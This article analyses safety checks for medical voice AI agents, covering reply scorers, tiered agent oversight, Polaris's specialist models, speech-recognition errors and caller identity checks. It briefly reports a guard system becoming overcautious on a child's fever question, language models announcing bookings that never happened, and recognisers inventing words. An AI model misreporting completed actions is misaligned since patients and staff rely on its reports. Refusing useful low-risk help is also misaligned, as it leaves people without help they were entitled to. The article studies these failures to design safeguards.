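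These results are encouraging for routine questions, but they provide almost no evidence about the router. The researchers tested the system without its memory and retrieval components, but reported no such test for the emergency rules. The paper does not show how many emergencies the router would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. A clinic that wants to use such a rule on the telephone would need to test it separately, with recordings of people describing heart attacks, strokes and overdoses in their own words.

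### Scoring a reply before the patient hears it

If the language model writes a reply, software can still inspect the draft before turning it into speech. In *CareGuardAI*, Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026) built a system for written medical questions that scores each draft, then releases, revises or blocks it.

Before a reply is drafted, a small language model from Microsoft, Phi-3.5, puts the patient's question into one of six risk categories and looks for facts that would make an answer riskier, such as pregnancy, age or severe symptoms. If it can't find them, it asks the patient a multiple-choice question. Fixed rules then turn the category and the answers into instructions, such as "do not prescribe", for GPT-4o-mini, which writes the reply.

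Two evaluators score the draft, each on a scale from 1 to 5. One scores clinical risk, where 1 means harmless information and 5 means a danger to life. Its scale is adapted from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices. The other scores the risk of hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported claims. It gives one mark for wrong facts and one for faulty reasoning, and the higher mark counts. The system releases the draft only if

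clinical risk ≤ 2 and hallucination risk ≤ 2.

When a response fails evaluation, the system sends the evaluators' objections back to GPT-4o-mini, which gets up to three attempts to write a better one. If none passes, the system declines to answer and suggests that the patient consult a professional.

In one example, a parent asks what to give a child with a fever of 101°F. A draft reply that gives doses of acetaminophen and ibuprofen scores 4 on both scales. The revised reply recommends consulting a healthcare professional, adds that the right medicine depends on age and weight, and scores 2 and 1. It is safer but gives the parent little help. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be too cautious with low-risk questions.

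In Ruth's case, this kind of check has the weakness described above. The clinical evaluator looks for diagnoses, prescriptions, approval of harmful actions, misinformation and bias, and "I can offer you Tuesday at 10" contains none of them. The evaluator also sees the patient's words, so it might mark the reply down for ignoring what she said about her chest, but nothing in its list of violations requires it to.

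Nasarian and colleagues tested the system on three sets of text: 466 risky questions of the kind patients ask, 450 requests for unsafe medical help, and 200 items that test for hallucination. On the first set, the instructions alone cut the share of unsafe replies from 19.7% to 2.8%. With the whole system, 98.7%, 99.8% and 99.5% of replies met both thresholds on the three sets, respectively, compared with 84.5%, 86.7% and 60% for GPT-4o-mini without it.

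The last group of figures is weaker than it looks, because the system's own evaluators decided which replies passed. When the researchers tested the hallucination evaluator separately, it scored an AUROC of 77%. This means roughly that, given one true answer and one invented answer, it would rate the invented one as riskier 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because it gets nearly a quarter of these comparisons wrong, its judgments can't establish that 99.5% of replies are reliable.

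There is also little evidence that the revision loop works, because it hardly ever ran. The system revised 0.2% of replies on the first set and 1.1% on the second, or about six replies in total. Nearly all of the improvement on those two sets must have come from the instructions that GPT-4o-mini received before it wrote anything. On the third set, the pass rate fell from 99.5% to 58% without the hallucination evaluator, yet the full system had revised only 0.5% of its replies, so it's not clear how the evaluator made such a difference.

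### Asking someone more senior

In hospitals, a nurse with a difficult case asks a doctor, and the doctor asks a specialist. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) imitates this with language models. One program decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns up to three agents to the first tier, two to the second and one to the third. Each agent is a language model told to act as, say, a nurse or a cardiologist. It outputs a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasons, and a yes or no on whether to pass the case up.

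A case becomes a candidate for the next tier if any agent votes to escalate it, or if the agents in a tier agree to do so after discussion. The tier above can accept the case or send it back with comments. A final agent then reads all the opinions and makes the decision.

This voting rule suits a caller like Ruth. If two agents treat her remark as a request about Friday and the third flags a possible heart problem, the third vote is enough to trigger a review. But the next tier can decline the case, and it has so few agents that one bad judgement there may undo this protection.

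Kim and colleagues also found that many of their system's requests for a human came from agents with confidence above 0.90 that had rated the case as high or critical risk. A voice agent that escalates only when its confidence is low would therefore miss many cases that should go to a person. For example, it should call the nurse when it has high confidence that a patient's chest tightness is dangerous.

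The researchers compared the system with ten other methods on five benchmarks, four in text and one that pairs text with images. None used speech. They report that the system did best on four of the five. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, it scored 62.0% on a triage benchmark, and the next best method scored 57.1%. However, this benchmark tests the ethics of allocating care, such as fairness towards patients who compete for it, not how soon a caller needs a doctor. Another result is hard to interpret because the paper describes a lower harmfulness score as safer but treats the highest score, its own 4.85, as the best.

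When the researchers removed agents, performance fell most without the three agents in the first tier and least without the single agent in the third. Some of that difference may reflect the loss of three agents instead of one. But the system also performed nearly as well with its strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above as with the strongest models in every tier. This makes sense because a case that the first tier wrongly clears never reaches the higher tiers. A clinic with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the layer that handles the caller's first sentences.

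In a small study with clinicians, feedback from doctors raised the system's accuracy on 20 triage scenarios from 40% (eight correct answers) to 60% (twelve). The 40% accuracy without feedback does not support letting such a system work alone.

### One main model and thirty specialists

Hippocratic AI's Polaris is the only one of the four designs with published results from live patient calls. A main language model holds the conversation, and more than thirty specialist models support it. Among other jobs, they identify medicines that the caller has taken or stopped, check for overdoses, check whether an over-the-counter drug is unsafe for someone with the caller's condition, verify identity, assess laboratory results and vital signs, and decide when to escalate. Some guide the main model while it prepares a reply. Others take longer, and the system waits for them before taking a sensitive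 action.

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* describes a scheduling call in which these specialists would be more useful than a list of emergencies. The caller reported several recent falls, including one in which she hit her head, along with severe weakness, bruising, a painful hip and low mood. No single symptom was necessarily an emergency, but together they were worrying, and the agent transferred her to a member of staff. The company chose this example, so it doesn't show how often Polaris responds this well.

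The same paper compares GPT-4o, Polaris's main model alone, and the full system, including its specialists. The table gives the error rates that Hippocratic AI reports.

| Task | GPT-4o | Main model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Escalation to a person | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Laboratory results and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Booking appointments | 23.1% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
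| Filling in forms | 64.6% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Recognising medical words | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Getting through another organisation's phone menu | 49.7% | 18.0% | 18.0% |

The first column, GPT-4o, matters least because that model came out in May 2024, almost two years before the paper, and better models were available by the time Hippocratic AI published. The company says it chose GPT-4o because it was among the most common defaults for voice agents. That is a fair description of the market, but a hospital buying an agent now would want a comparison with a current model.

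The change from the second column to the third is meant to show what the checks add, regardless of the baseline's age. If both columns measure the same thing, the specialists and verifiers stop 99.7% of the main model's medication errors and about 99% of its escalation errors. This would be an extraordinary result, because few safety measures in medicine catch such a large share of errors.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. Hippocratic AI measured its own product. It says the clinical error rates come from audits of live patient calls, but it doesn't clearly explain how it scored GPT-4o or the main model alone on those calls. If those models were scored on how they continued recorded conversations, the test was different from leading a call from the start. The columns may also count different things. If the last one gives errors as a share of all connected calls,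 as the company's overall safety figure does, then calls that never mention a medicine lower the medication error rate.

The full system misrecognises medical words as often as the main model does, since its specialists mostly work on text that speech recognition has already produced. Yet the system gets medications wrong in only 0.01% of cases. It may ask enough clarifying questions to catch nearly every misheard drug, or the two rates may have different denominators. The paper doesn't explain how the two figures relate.

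The table supports the general claim that a model with separate checks makes fewer errors than a model alone. Only an outside test that used the same calls and scoring for every set-up could establish how many fewer.

### Checks around a booking

A tool call is easier to check than a sentence, because the clinic's own records show whether it was right. Polaris surrounds each one with three kinds of check, which the paper calls preconditions, input validation and post-conditions. If Ruth's chest turned out to be fine and she still wanted to move her appointment, they could work like this:

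1. Before the booking, the software checks that Ruth has passed the identity check, that Friday's appointment exists and belongs to her, and that no specialist has raised an unresolved warning about a symptom.
2. It then validates the details. "Next Tuesday" has to become a real date on which Dr Osei sees patients, with a free slot of the right length.
3. After the booking, it queries the calendar and looks for the new appointment under Ruth's name.
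4. Only when it has found the appointment does the agent tell Ruth that she is booked.

The order also matters in smaller ways, such as when rescheduling. An agent should book Ruth's Tuesday appointment before it cancels her Friday one, so that a failure halfway through leaves her with two appointments instead of none.

The fourth step guards against language models announcing actions that never happened. "You're all set for Tuesday" is a likely sentence at the end of a scheduling call, and a model may produce it even if the booking failed. The patient then arrives without an appointment. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* reports that, across thousands of audited interactions, Polaris announced a false booking in 0.49% of scheduling calls without a live check of the calendar and in 0.13% with one. The company says a slower check found the remaining false bookings within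 minutes, early enough for staff to call the patient back.

These are again the company's own figures, and the counts behind them may be small. In 5,000 interactions, for example, 0.49% would be about 25 false bookings and 0.13% would be six or seven. Still, this result is easier to believe than the medication figures because the software only has to check whether the appointment is in the calendar.

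The calendar can't show whether Ruth said "Tuesday" or "Thursday", so Polaris reads back names, phone numbers, dates and medicines, and saves them only after the caller explicitly confirms them.

The calendar also cannot show whether Ruth should be booking anything, which is why the condition about unresolved warnings is useful. If a specialist model recognises a possible heart attack, ordinary software refuses the booking until someone has dealt with the warning. Without that condition, the specialist model can only advise the main model, which may continue with the booking anyway.

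### Three checks, one transcript

In the call about the swollen calf, one word missing from the transcript defeated three checks at once. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If a symptom rule, an escalation specialist and a reply check each miss 5% of urgent symptoms, independently of one another, the share that all three miss is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

That is one urgent caller in 8,000. The figure changes if speech recognition sometimes misses the symptom before the checks run, for instance by leaving out "my chest's" from Ruth's remark.

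If a share *s* of urgent callers have their symptom lost in this way, and the checks are otherwise independent, the joint miss rate is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*³,

where *m* is the miss rate of each check when the transcript is right. Take *s* as 2%, which is only an illustration. For each check still to miss 5% overall, *m* must be about 3.1%. The joint miss rate is then 2.003%, or about one urgent caller in 50, which is 160 times worse than the independent case. Even if the transcript loses the symptom for only one urgent caller in 1,000, the joint rate is 0.11%, nine times worse.

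A vendor that tested each check separately would find a 5% miss rate in both cases and could easily multiply the rates to get a combined miss rate of one in 8,000. Only a test of the whole system, starting from audio, would reveal the difference. With *s* at 2%, adding more checks of the same kind, however many, could lower the combined miss rate by at most 0.003 percentage points.

Checks can share a model as well as a transcript. In the main experiments on tiered oversight, the nurse, the physician and the specialist were all Gemini 2.5 Pro with different instructions, so a gap in that model's medical knowledge would affect all three. Kim and colleagues concede that agents built on the same model may make correlated errors, but they don't measure how often this happens. CareGuardAI uses models from Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, but both of its evaluators use the same Meta model, LLaMA-3.1-8B.

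A better way to make the checks independent is to give them different information. The calendar check already does this, since it doesn't rely on the transcript to find out whether a booking exists. A check that works directly from the audio wouldn't rely on the transcript either. Ruth's medical record could also help, because "tight" means something different from a patient with heart disease. The simplest option may be to have the agent ask everyone who moves an appointment whether they are feeling unwell today. Ruth would then have a second chance to mention her chest, even if the transcript missed it the first time. The question would add a few seconds to each of these calls, though nearly all the callers would be fine.

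Adding checks also increases false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of harmless calls, and any one of them can send a call to a nurse, then about 14% of harmless calls (1 − 0.95³) will be transferred unnecessarily. Designers can reduce this by requiring two checks to agree, but then the system will miss more urgent callers.

### How long can the caller wait?

Every check takes time, and on the telephone there is very little of it. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* gives a budget for the silence between the caller's last word and the agent's first:

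time to first audio = detecting the end of speech + finishing the transcript + the language model's first words + the first synthesised sound + playback delay.

Hippocratic AI aims to keep the total response delay under about one second in a typical exchange. It allows 150 to 300 milliseconds to detect the end of speech and finish the transcript, about 500 for the language model to start its reply, and 100 to 200 for speech synthesis. These add up to 750 to 1,000 milliseconds before any playback delay, so there is almost no room for a check that starts only after the model has finished a draft.

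The budget is a target, and it is ambitious compared with the 2.4 to 3.1 seconds that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured. The 700 milliseconds of silence in Qiu and colleagues' design alone is more than twice the time Hippocratic AI allows for detecting the end of speech and finishing the transcript.

CareGuardAI takes 13.8 seconds on average to answer a question. Nasarian and colleagues consider this practical, and it may be for a written service. But in a phone call with ten exchanges, it would mean more than two minutes of silence. Tiered oversight has a similar problem. If three agents in the first tier each spoke three times, one after another, and each contribution took a second, Ruth would wait nine seconds before her case reached the second tier. Faster hardware would help, but neither design suits a live conversation without changes. Both would work better after the call, or during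 a pause that the caller expects.

Polaris saves time by running its specialist models in parallel with the main model. If thirty models each took 400 milliseconds and ran in sequence, the caller would wait 12 seconds. In parallel, the wait is only as long as the slowest model takes. But with thirty models, one is often slow. If each is late on 1% of turns, independently of the others, at least one will be late on 26% of turns (1 − 0.99³⁰).

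Designers then have to choose what happens when a check is late. If the agent waits, the caller hears silence on a quarter of turns. If it speaks without the check, the caller loses that layer of protection whenever the servers are busy. Healink instead escalates the case when a language model exceeds its time limit. This is the safest choice for an occasional failure, but no clinic has enough nurses to take over a quarter of all turns. A voice agent therefore has to wait for the few checks that matter to its next sentence and let the others finish in the background.

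A background check may finish after the agent has spoken. Suppose the agent has just offered Ruth an appointment on Tuesday at 10 when a check warns about her chest tightness. The agent can still ask, "Before I book that, is your chest tight now?", and Ruth has lost only a few seconds. A wrong dose is harder to correct because the patient may already have written it down, so the agent should wait to say any sentence that contains a dose until the relevant check has finished.

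The time available for safety checks depends on what the agent is about to do. A fixed symptom rule can run on the partial transcript while the caller is still talking, so it adds no delay. A booking can take several seconds, since callers are used to hearing human receptionists say "one moment while I change that."

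## How do speech errors become patient-safety errors?

A misheard word becomes dangerous when someone acts on it. For example, a nurse might read that a patient has no chest pain when the patient reported having it, or a doctor might copy a wrong dose from a call summary. How often this happens depends much more on which words speech recognition gets wrong than on how many.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). Someone writes down exactly what the caller said, and software counts the differences between this reference and the transcript:

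WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number in the reference.

Suppose a patient says, "No chest pain today, but I took two of the hydroxyzine tablets last night because my skin was so itchy." The sentence has 20 words, so each error adds 5 percentage points to the word error rate.

| Error in the transcript | WER | What a nurse would conclude |
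|---|---|---|
| "No" is missing | 5% | The patient has chest pain |
| "Hydralazine" replaces "hydroxyzine" | 5% | The patient took a blood pressure drug |
| "Ten" replaces "two" | 5% | The patient took an overdose |
| "But", "of", "the" and "so" are missing | 20% | Exactly what the patient meant |

The transcript with the worst score is the only one that a nurse could safely use.

Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, proposes a second error rate that covers only medical terms, using a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. Popoca Moran and colleagues used a similar measure for sums of money in their freight negotiations. A medical-term error rate would catch the wrong drug in the table but not the missing "no" or the wrong number, so a clinic needs to count those errors separately.

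WER also gives the least weight to the shortest answers. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied 2,073 follow-up calls that Ufonia's voice agent made to eye patients. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long. If a patient speaks 400 words in a call and the recogniser's only error is turning one "no" into "now", the WER for that call is 0.25%.

Clinicians' judgements confirm that WER is a poor guide to harm. For *WER is Unaware* (2025), Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues had two clinicians compare 298 patient remarks with faulty transcripts of them and judge whether each fault would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Of these remarks, 123 came from real calls by Dora and the rest from mock consultations in general practice. WER tracked the clinicians' ratings poorly, and newer measures that compare meaning did only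 somewhat better. The researchers deliberately chose remarks with errors, so the sample's average WER of about 50% isn't Dora's normal rate.

Ellis and colleagues, several of whom work for Ufonia, also set up a language model to rate the errors. Its ratings matched the clinicians' final ratings in 90% of 50 test cases. But the model needs a correct transcript for comparison, which nobody has during a live call.

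### "Fifteen" heard as "fifty"

Suppose a voice agent calls Daniel, who has diabetes and left hospital last week, and asks how much insulin he took last night. He says "fifteen units", but the transcript reads "fifty units". The words differ mainly in stress and a final "n", which a poor phone line can easily hide. If nobody corrects the number, a doctor may later mistake fifty units for Daniel's usual dose and prescribe it, which could be fatal.

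The agent has four chances to catch the error. The first is recognition confidence, a score many recognisers give each word for how likely it is to be right. If "fifty" scores 0.55 and the agent's threshold is 0.8, the agent treats the number as doubtful. But if the line cut off the end of Daniel's word, "fifty" may score 0.93 and pass. A higher threshold would catch more of these errors, but the agent would also question many numbers it had heard correctly.

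Polaris has an extra check for one-word answers. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, the system lists words that sound similar, such as "five" and "fine", and a second model chooses the one that best fits the conversation. This adds only 100 milliseconds. It wouldn't help Daniel, though, because "fifty units" is two words. Even if he had just said "fifteen", the conversation might not show which number he meant, since some patients take fifteen units and others take fifty.

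The next check compares the answer with Daniel's record, which lists 15 units at bedtime. A fixed rule can flag any large difference, however confident the recogniser was. This works only if the record is up to date, but the hospital may have changed his dose at discharge. The rule also misses errors that match the record. Suppose another patient should take fifty units but took only fifteen because her insulin pen ran out. If the recogniser transcribes her "fifteen" as "fifty", the answer matches her prescription, and nobody learns that she missed more than two-thirds of her dose.

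This comparison is less independent if the recogniser has already used information from the patient's record. Polaris gives its recogniser personal details such as the caller's address and known medicines, which helps it write "Geary" instead of "Gear" in a street name. If designers also gave it the prescribed dose, it would be more likely to get Daniel's "fifteen" right. But if he had taken fifty units by mistake and said so, it would also be more likely to write "fifteen". If it did, the later comparison would find no difference between the transcript and the record.

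If either check raises a doubt, the agent can ask a targeted question. "Was that one-five or five-zero?" gives Daniel two answers that sound different, whereas "Could you repeat that?" would get the same word over the same line. Polaris asks such targeted questions when confidence is low, when a drug or dose is implausible, or when an answer doesn't fit the conversation. They can't help with an error that no earlier check detected. They also have to be neutral, because a patient who has taken too much may gladly say yes to "You mean fifteen, don't you?"

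Read-back doesn't depend on an earlier check, because the agent can repeat every dose it hears. When the agent says, "I have five-zero units last night. Is that right?", Daniel can correct the number, and he is the only person on the call who knows what he took. Read-back is therefore the most useful of the four checks here, but people agree without listening, especially after several read-backs in a row. If the agent says "fifty" instead of the separate digits, Daniel may also hear "fifteen" and confirm it.

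The system must also recognise Daniel's confirmation correctly. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review, cites an earlier evaluation in which Google and Amazon systems misrecognised sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" more than 90% of the time. An agent should therefore save a dose only after a clear yes. If Daniel believes he took fifteen units but set his pen to fifty, his answer will pass all four checks. Only a question about his blood sugar or how he feels might reveal the mistake.

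Callers correct themselves too, as in "fifteen, no, sixteen". Popoca Moran and colleagues tested this with a caller who changed a price from 18,000 to 18,500, and judged from the agent's reply which figure it had understood. Clinics could test doses the same way, since an agent can transcribe the correction perfectly and still use the first number.

### Hippocratic AI's figures

Hippocratic AI has published error rates for recognition and clarification. The first four rows of the table compare an unnamed commercial recogniser with the company's own. The last row compares the company's main language model alone with the full system, which includes the specialist models.

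| What the company measured | Comparison | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| WER on general speech | Commercial and own recogniser | 6.47% and 5.92% |
| WER on medical speech | Commercial and own recogniser | 15.69% and 7.76% |
| One-word answers | Commercial and own recogniser | 2.4% and 0.2% |
| Drugs and numbers | Commercial and own recogniser | 4.2% and 0.5% |

| Clarification | Main model alone and full system | 7.8% and 2.0% |

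The improvement in recognising medical speech is plausible. Hippocratic AI trained its recogniser on drug lists and medical forms, and older commercial systems handled drug names poorly, almost never transcribing "metoprolol succinate" correctly. But both WER comparisons use the company's own test recordings, and other recordings could show a smaller gap.

The figure for one-word answers is harder to interpret. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* credits the second check with the fall from 2.4% to 0.2%, but the supporting table compares two different recognisers. Some of the improvement may come from the new recogniser, and the published numbers don't separate the two effects.

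The specialist models leave the 7.3% error rate for medical words unchanged, but the last row suggests that the full system recovers from more of its misunderstandings by asking callers about them. This is a sensible design because some words will always be unclear on the telephone, though it depends on callers being able to answer the questions. Even with an error rate of 0.5% for drugs and numbers, a service that records 1,000 of these a day would make about five errors daily.

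All these figures describe Polaris 4. Hippocratic AI (2026) announced Polaris 5.0 on April 30, so a hospital that buys the system now should ask for new measurements.

### Words nobody said

A recogniser can also add words, including whole sentences. The best-studied example is Whisper, a free speech recogniser from OpenAI that many products use. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested it on 42 recordings of background hiss without any speech, and the large-v3 version produced words for 61.9% of them. The part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model trained to produce fluent text, and it does so even when there is little or no speech to guide it.

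Many of these inventions are short. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same version produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. The text often consisted of repeated acknowledgements. On a call with read-back, an invented acknowledgement could cause harm. If Daniel puts down the phone to check his insulin pen and "okay" appears in the transcript, the agent will record that he has confirmed fifty units.

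A voice activity detector should prevent most of this by sending only speech to the recogniser. The error rate also depends heavily on the type of recording. In real audio, Zolkepli found invented words and runaway repetition in 0.39% of clips from conference calls and 54.70% of clips from noisy YouTube audio. A call from a quiet kitchen is probably closer to the conference calls, but a call with the television on may not be.

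Training a recogniser to output nothing during silence can make it miss real speech. After this training, one Malay version of Whisper produced words for only 16.7% of silent clips, but its recognition of short spoken phrases fell from 69.8% to 41.1%. For a patient whose whole answer is "yes", missing that word could be worse than inventing words during silence. Zolkepli got better results by training on silence together with spoken versions of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The share of silent clips that produced words then fell to 2.4%, and recognition of the short spoken phrases rose to 82.7%.

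Recognisers other than Whisper may rarely invent text. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* found invented text in 57 of 200 dictated records (28.5%) with Whisper large-v2, but in at most one record with each of nine other set-ups. Dictation is easier to transcribe than a phone call, but the difference between Whisper and the others is large enough that a clinic should ask which recogniser its agent uses. Polaris uses Whisper only to process sound and has another model write the transcripts, so these rates don't apply to it directly.

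Errors can multiply when a language model summarises a transcript. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* describes a model that wrote 327 nursing notes from speech. An automatic check found invented content in 8.56% of the notes when the model worked from human transcripts, and in 20% when it worked from the output of an unadapted speech recogniser. Tuning the recogniser, without changing the model that wrote the notes, reduced the figure to 7.95%, about the same as with human transcripts.

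A transcript can also attribute words to the wrong person. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* found turn-taking errors in 7.3% of turns across 12 simulated consultations. Attribution is easier for a voice agent because the system can identify its own words. But it may still attribute someone else's words to the patient, such as when her husband shouts "she took fifty!" from the next room.

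### What the transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript loses the tone of an answer. In two of the calls that Michael and colleagues studied, patients answered similar questions with "Some of the time." Listeners judged one patient to be frustrated and the other not, but a program that reads only the words can't distinguish the two answers. This matters because a frustrated patient may say "fine" just to end the call.

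The study's 30 calls included 39 frustrated one-word answers. Using the transcript alone, each of five language models caught only three or four. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 when given the audio and told to pay attention to delivery, but only four when given the audio with a general instruction. A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse overall with audio than with text. Giving a language model the audio therefore does not guarantee that it will use the speaker's tone.

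Most of these researchers work for Ufonia. They chose some of the calls because the patients were likely to be frustrated, so the numbers don't show how common frustration is. Independent studies from 2025 and 2026 tend to use dictation or staged consultations, and there is little evidence from real medical phone calls.

### Accents, age, speech impairment and language

An average WER can also hide high error rates for some callers. An overall WER of 8% could mean 6% for nine callers in ten and 26% for the tenth. If the tenth caller has a strong accent, the agent may ask them to repeat almost every answer, and some people will hang up before they mention a symptom.

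Older speech recognisers also had large gaps in accuracy between groups of speakers. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites an earlier study of home healthcare in which one Amazon recogniser had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* cites older work in which a recogniser trained on English made more errors with Scottish speakers than with Americans or New Zealanders. The same paper adds that some people change their accents so that software will understand them. Recognisers have improved since then, but a lower average error rate doesn't show that the gaps have closed.

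Callers with speech impairments have more varied problems. Parkinson's disease can cause dysarthria, weak or slurred speech that general-purpose recognisers need adaptation to handle reliably. People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may pause for a long time between words. In 2024, researchers ran more than 13,000 clips from a collection of aphasia recordings through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were potentially harmful. Invented text was more common for speakers with longer pauses.

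Better recognition of slurred speech could hide a medical emergency. Slurring that began an hour ago can be a sign of a stroke, but a good recogniser will transcribe the words cleanly, and every later check that relies on the text will miss the slurring. An agent that understands impaired speech should also have a check that analyses the audio and determines whether the caller normally speaks this way.

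Less of this evidence covers age, although many patients who get follow-up calls are old. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, one paediatric cardiologist wanted proof that such tools work for women, young people and old people, because developers had tested earlier dictation systems mostly on men. This is one doctor's opinion, but a hospital can easily act on it by asking vendors for error rates by age and sex.

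Differences between languages can be much larger than differences between accents. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 20 recordings in each of 58 languages and counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, because some languages don't put spaces between words. The error rate for a typical language was 7.5%, but very high rates in the worst languages raised the mean to 30.5%. A clinic can't detect this problem from English results. One Malay version of Whisper had the same 3.5% word error rate on English as the original, but in a typical language it made more character errors than there were characters in the correct transcript.

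Hippocratic AI says that Polaris 5.0 works in Mandarin and Spanish and can switch languages during a call. This is useful for bilingual families, but a clinic should test each language separately and also test mixed speech, because a patient may describe her pain in Spanish and name her tablets in English.

### Does the caller understand the reply?

Speech errors can also occur when the agent speaks to the patient. Suppose the agent correctly says, "Hold your metformin tomorrow morning." To a nurse, "hold" means skip, but the patient may think she should keep taking it. Or she may not hear the sentence because a bus is passing. The transcript will show correct advice in both cases.

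Patients can reread written instructions to catch something they missed. *Voice Safety Architecture*, a developer's undated documentation and not a study, says that callers can't do this with a spoken warning and that older people are especially likely to miss one that goes by quickly. An agent can put the most important instruction in its own short sentence, say it slowly, and then send a text message to patients who can read one.

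It can also ask the patient to explain the instruction, which nurses call teach-back: "Just so I know I was clear, what will you do with your metformin tomorrow?" This is more informative than "Do you understand?", which people tend to answer with yes. But the reply also goes through speech recognition, and if that drops a "not", a wrong answer could look right.

Developers have mostly measured how good a voice sounds, which is easier to measure than whether patients understand it. Hippocratic AI had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare its new voice with the old one on qualities such as warmth and clarity, and the new voice won about two-thirds of the trials. Human listeners also preferred it. A pleasant voice may keep patients on the line, but these tests didn't measure whether anyone could repeat a dose afterwards.

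Sevgi and colleagues asked seven Turkish speakers to listen to a recorded call in Turkish before the planned trial at Moorfields. A group this small can find confusing phrases and suggest better ones, but it can't establish how many patients will understand the agent when they are alone, in pain and unable to replay the call.

A patient who understands the advice may still be unable to follow it. "Go to the emergency department now" is correct advice for many symptoms, but it is not much use to someone without a car at two in the morning. The agent needs to ask whether the caller can get there and, if not, offer an ambulance or a nurse.

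### One failure that blocks a launch

In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes testing the whole path from the patient's words to the patient's actions. The framework has six domains: recognition of clinically important speech, preservation of its meaning, fit with local medical practice, recognition of risk with a workable handover to a person, the caller's understanding and ability to act, and governance across all of these.

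The central idea is the non-compensatory safety gate, under which a good result in one domain can't make up for a critical failure in another. Before testing, the evaluators define the agent's purpose and what counts as a critical failure, and clinicians judge whether one has occurred. If an agent scores 99% in five domains and 80% at recognising risk, its average is almost 96%, but a gate on risk recognition could still stop its launch. Hussein's own example is a hypothetical follow-up call in Somali after surgery, in which one missed warning sign could block deployment despite a good average.

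A gate that blocks a launch after a single critical failure suits speech errors well, because a lost "no" or a wrong dose barely changes an average. It would also prevent good results in English from hiding failures in Somali. But the result depends heavily on how many test calls the evaluators make. An agent that misses one warning sign in 200 has a 78% chance of getting through 50 test calls without a miss, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000. The gate therefore needs a fixed number of test calls for each language and type of symptom.

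A strict gate could also reject an agent that misses fewer warning signs than the clinic's current phone service, though the clinic would still have good reason to fix the known fault first. Hussein sets no universal thresholds and describes the framework as an untested conceptual proposal. Prospective studies with patients and clinicians are needed to find out whether it is practical and whether patients would do better under it.

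## What must callers be told, and how is their identity checked?

A California clinic's voice agent might call Rosa, who is 71, to ask how she is recovering from a hip operation. Rosa may answer, but so may her daughter Elena, a neighbour or a stranger who now has her old number. The agent can't tell who has answered, so it has to identify itself fully while saying almost nothing about Rosa.

### The opening of a call

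The table gives one workable order.

| Step | What the agent says | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling | "Hello, this is Eastside Health." | Rosa can compare the name with the one on her hospital letter |
| That it is an AI | "I'm an AI assistant, not a person." | The listener knows this before deciding what to say |
| Purpose, in neutral words | "I have a routine call for Rosa Vega." | "Hip operation" would reveal the surgery to anyone who answered |
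| Recording | "We record our calls." | The listener can object before saying anything private |
| How to reach a person | "Say 'staff' at any time to reach a person." | Rosa may need help with the identity check itself |
| Identity | "Am I speaking with Rosa? What's your date of birth?" | Nothing about her health comes before this |
| Full purpose | "I'm calling about your hip." | The agent now has good reason to think it is talking to Rosa |

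This is 43 words through the end of the identity questions, or about 17 seconds at 150 words a minute. Designers can shorten it, but reordering the steps causes problems.

The agent states its purpose twice because a call with no stated reason sounds like a scam, while giving the full reason at once could tell a stranger about the operation. Even the clinic's name can reveal too much. A colleague who answers a call from "Eastside Oncology" will guess that Rosa has cancer, so a hospital may prefer to use its general name until the agent has checked who is there. The recording notice can also come too late, because software that starts recording when the line connects stores the listener's first words before the notice is given.

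Calls from patients need a different order: the fixed emergency rules have to run from the caller's first word, without waiting for an identity check. If Elena rings and says that her mother can't breathe, the agent doesn't need a date of birth before it acts. The identity check should limit only what the agent tells a caller, so someone who fails it must still be able to report a symptom.

### Checking identity in both directions

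HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a clinic to verify the identity and authority of people who ask for a patient's health information, unless the clinic already knows them. The law leaves the method largely to the clinic.

In a typical phone check, the caller gives a name, a date of birth and perhaps a ZIP code. This stops most strangers but not relatives or former partners, who often know all three. A code sent by text message shows that the caller has Rosa's phone, but the caller may be Elena. Caller ID is weaker evidence because fraudsters can fake the number. A clinic can ask for more proof when more is at stake. For example, it could accept a name and date of birth to move an appointment but also require a code before giving out test results.

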